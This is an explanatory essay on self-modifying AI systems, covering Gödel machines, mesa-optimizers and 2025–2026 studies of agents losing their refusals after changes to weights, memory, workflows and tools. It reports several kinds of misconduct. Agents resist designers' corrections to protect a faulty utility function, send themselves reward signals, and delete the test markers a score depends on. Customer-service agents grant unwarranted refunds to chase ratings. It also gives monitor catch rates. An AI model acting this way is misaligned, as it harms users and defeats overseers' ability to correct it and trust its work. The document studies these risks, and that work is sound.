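A Gödel machine evaluates changes to itself as a realistic agent does, because its target theorem uses the present utility function to assess everything the new software would do. Its first solver may be far from optimal, but it can't rewrite the machine without a proof. A designer can read the utility function in the axioms, and the machine can replace that function only after proving that the replacement scores higher under the old one.

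But the machine uses the old function to judge the replacement only in advance. In the earlier example of a rich customer who pays the repair shop for permanent priority, the deal scores higher under the old function before the payment. Once the money has arrived, treating everyone equally again would score higher under that function, but the machine no longer uses it. The machine can therefore end up with a different goal from the one it used to approve the rewrite.

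The machine also preserves its utility function even if that function is bad. Suppose the shop's function counts only total waiting time. If enough short jobs come in every day, a nine-hour job may never be started. The owner notices and wants to add a penalty for very long waits. The corrected program would do worse by the present function, so the machine has a reason to prevent the correction. Everitt and colleagues expect realistic agents to resist their designers in this way. They add that an agent meant to learn its goal gradually has a reason to stop learning and keep its current goal. An agent designed to explore may likewise remove its own exploration, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility.

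A utility function can also count reward signals instead of what they stand for. Schmidhuber's usual formula adds up reward inputs, such as the "11" in his sample axiom, whatever caused them. Suppose the shop's machine receives "11" whenever a customer presses a button marked "satisfied". If the machine could send itself that signal, it might prove from accurate axioms that it should do so all day and stop repairing cars. Schmidhuber called an environment uninteresting if repeating one action brings the most reward, but any environment becomes like this once the machine controls its own reward input.

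Keeping its original utility function doesn't stop an agent from altering its inputs, and Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't cover an agent that does this. If the chess program could make the board show a reward of 1 at every step, the realistic calculation would give 10 for doing so and 6 for playing chess. The program would cheat without changing its utility function, much as the DGM's node 114 got a perfect score by removing the markers its score relied on.

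Schmidhuber's notation allows the utility function to depend on the state of the environment, so a designer could in principle reward finished repairs instead of reports of them. The axioms would then have to define a finished repair in a way that the machine can't satisfy by editing a record. Nobody knows how to write such a definition for most of the work people care about.

### Goals that appear only in training

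The self-referential weight matrix has no utility function to preserve. The training loss expresses its goal, and the trained network contains only weights that led to a low loss. Hope's memory blocks compute a loss while the model is in use, but that loss measures how well they predict text, which is at most part of what the designers want.

Everitt and colleagues would probably not count the matrix's updates as self-modification. In their framework, a standard reinforcement learning program follows a single policy even though its behaviour changes as it learns, because one fixed rule maps its whole history to its next action. The same is true of a matrix with fixed starting weights and a fixed update equation. On this view, training determines the policy, and the open question is whether that policy still serves the training goal after a long or unfamiliar history.

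Training might, however, produce a network with a goal of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A mesa-optimizer is a learned optimizer. Its internal objective may differ from the training loss, as long as both favour the same behaviour on the training data. If a mesa-optimizer could also control its own updates, it might behave like a realistic agent and protect the wrong objective.

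The matrix's update equation contains no such search. At each step it computes one change and applies it, without generating or scoring alternatives. The delta rule is not evidence of a lasting objective, even though it is a step of gradient descent, which could be called a kind of search. People chose that rule, and the target it moves towards can be different at every step.

A search could still be hidden in the weights and spread over many steps. Researchers could test for one by changing the situation so that the usual response works against the supposed objective. Suppose the shop's learned rule raises *w* after days with long waits. A programmer could secretly reverse the effect of *w*, so that a higher value puts long jobs first. A rule that searches for shorter waits would try other values and begin to lower *w*, while a rule that had learned only a habit would keep raising *w* and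 make the waits longer. Passing this test wouldn't prove that the rule searches, because training might have included reversed shops and taught it a second habit. The evidence would be stronger if researchers found the objective inside the network, altered it, and saw the updates change to match.

Irie and colleagues measured accuracy and game scores, which can't show whether a network is searching among options or applying a learned habit, so the claim that these networks are mesa-optimizers is possible but unsupported. Their known failures have a simpler explanation, since the networks that overwrote what they had learned on earlier tasks were doing what their training loss rewarded. A language model like SEAL's seems more likely to perform a real search, because it could write out several self-edits and compare them before choosing one. In SEAL's experiments, though, a separate program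 compared the self-edits, and only during training.

There is also a good case that learned update rules are stable enough within a certain range of conditions. A rule that soon drifted from its task would have had a high training loss, and resetting the weights after each episode limits later errors. A network with no objective of its own has no reason to resist correction, so its designers can restore or retrain it, whereas a Gödel machine with the wrong utility function might try to stop them. This argument depends on how well the designers know the range, and the matrix loses accuracy on longer sequences, which suggests that the range can end not far beyond the training conditions.

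### Refusals after a change of weights

EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules. According to Ren and colleagues, it depended heavily on its user to remove rules that had drifted in unproductive directions. Researchers can measure one kind of drift in language models by comparing how many harmful requests a model refuses before and after self-modification.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, did this for several kinds of self-change. The table gives the results on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code:

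| What changed | System | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute Zero, 7 billion weights | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | Absolute Zero, 14 billion weights | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Memory | SE-Agent | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow | 36.3% | 5.6% |

In Absolute Zero, a model sets itself programming tasks, solves them and trains on rewards that come from running the code. After this training, the proportion of safe responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points in the four models tested. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training on two models and tested them every 10 steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. They also tested an agent that operates a computer and trains on tasks suited to its current ability. Its rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. For example, it refused before training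 to edit a video meant to frighten people and cause chaos, but made the edit afterwards.

The self-generated tasks could have had this effect even if they were harmless. A reward for correct code doesn't reinforce refusals, so they can fade in the same way as SEAL's earlier passages. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) note in *SEABench* that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training, so the effect doesn't require self-modification. Shao and colleagues didn't compare self-training with an equal amount of training on tasks chosen by people, so their results don't show that choosing its own tasks made a model less safe.

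The decline can also become abrupt. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, cites work in which small losses of alignment built up to a threshold and then led to a collapse. It also suggests that alignment declines because safety training lowers performance on reasoning tasks, so a process that improves performance favors changes that undo that training.

### Refusals after a change of agent code

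In the other two rows of the table, the model's weights stayed the same. SE-Agent, a coding agent, spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, summarised its strategies and received those notes with each new request. It then refused 54.4% of the malicious requests and fulfilled 20.6%, up from 0.6%. In the remaining quarter, it neither refused nor succeeded. The same model had refused more often without the notes, so deleting them should restore the earlier refusal rate. Undoing a change to the weights would require a saved copy of the old ones.

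AFlow rearranged the steps by which a model writes code. After 20 rounds, the resulting workflow generated three answers and selected one. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, which could be more harmful. If each answer independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals 4.8% of the time, close to the 5.6% refusal rate the researchers measured. Three answers to the same request are not independent, but the calculation shows that refusals could nearly disappear even if the model is no less likely to refuse in any single answer.

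Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested memory more thoroughly in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents based on seven models store experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful ones. Compliance with harmful requests rose for all seven models on all three sets of tests. With GPT-4o, the agent carried out 37% of harmful browser requests before building up a memory and 51% afterwards. Replacing the memory with extra instructions of the same length gave 38%, so the increase came from the memory's content rather than the prompt's length. Supplying more stored experiences at once made the agent less safe, although each one was harmless.

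Das and colleagues studied personal assistants that could rewrite their standing instructions, memory handling or tools. The changed assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while unchanged copies failed none. These numbers exaggerate the difference, because the researchers searched for tests that the changed assistant would fail and the unchanged one would pass. Across all the candidate tests from this search, the changed assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the unchanged ones 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer, but the tests still come from a search for failures, so neither percentage estimates how often an ordinary user would encounter a failure.

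### Losing refusals and changing goals

An agent that stops refusing harmful requests may be pursuing the same goal as before, with fewer restrictions or even the same ones. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet on household tasks, 39% of these cases occurred mainly because the memory had taught the agent the correct output format. The agent had previously failed to carry out the harmful request because it got the format wrong, so learning the format made it more dangerous by making it more competent.

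Most of the other cases came from stored procedures that encouraged the agents to act. When agents also stored examples of refusing harmful requests, they became safer but began to refuse harmless requests too. This suggests that memory mainly changed how readily the agents acted, rather than their goals.

A tool can cause harm with even less change in the agent. In the tests by Das and colleagues, one assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. Any later task that used the tool could leak those details, even if the assistant reasoned sensibly about the task. A program that monitored one model's written reasoning caught about 89% of the harmful outputs that followed memory changes, but only 55% of those that followed tool changes.

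The results closest to a changed goal come from simulated customer service. Shao and colleagues ran 100 rounds in which an agent served customers and remembered their ratings. The agent behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had adopted the rule that refunds bring good ratings, and its safety collapsed. In a larger test with 40 handwritten cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned high ratings, against the interests of users or the business, in more than 60% of cases. Without the memory, none of the models did so. The handwritten cases show that such a memory can redirect a model, but not how often agents would build one in ordinary use.

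These agents were pursuing ratings instead of the service the ratings stood for. A Gödel machine that counts reward signals has the same flaw. But the agents' aim came from notes in the prompt and was not very firm. An instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently lowered the average rate of such behaviour from 71.8% to 51.4%. To show that self-modification had given an agent a new goal, researchers would have to remove the notes and the easy route to high ratings, and find that the agent looked for another route.
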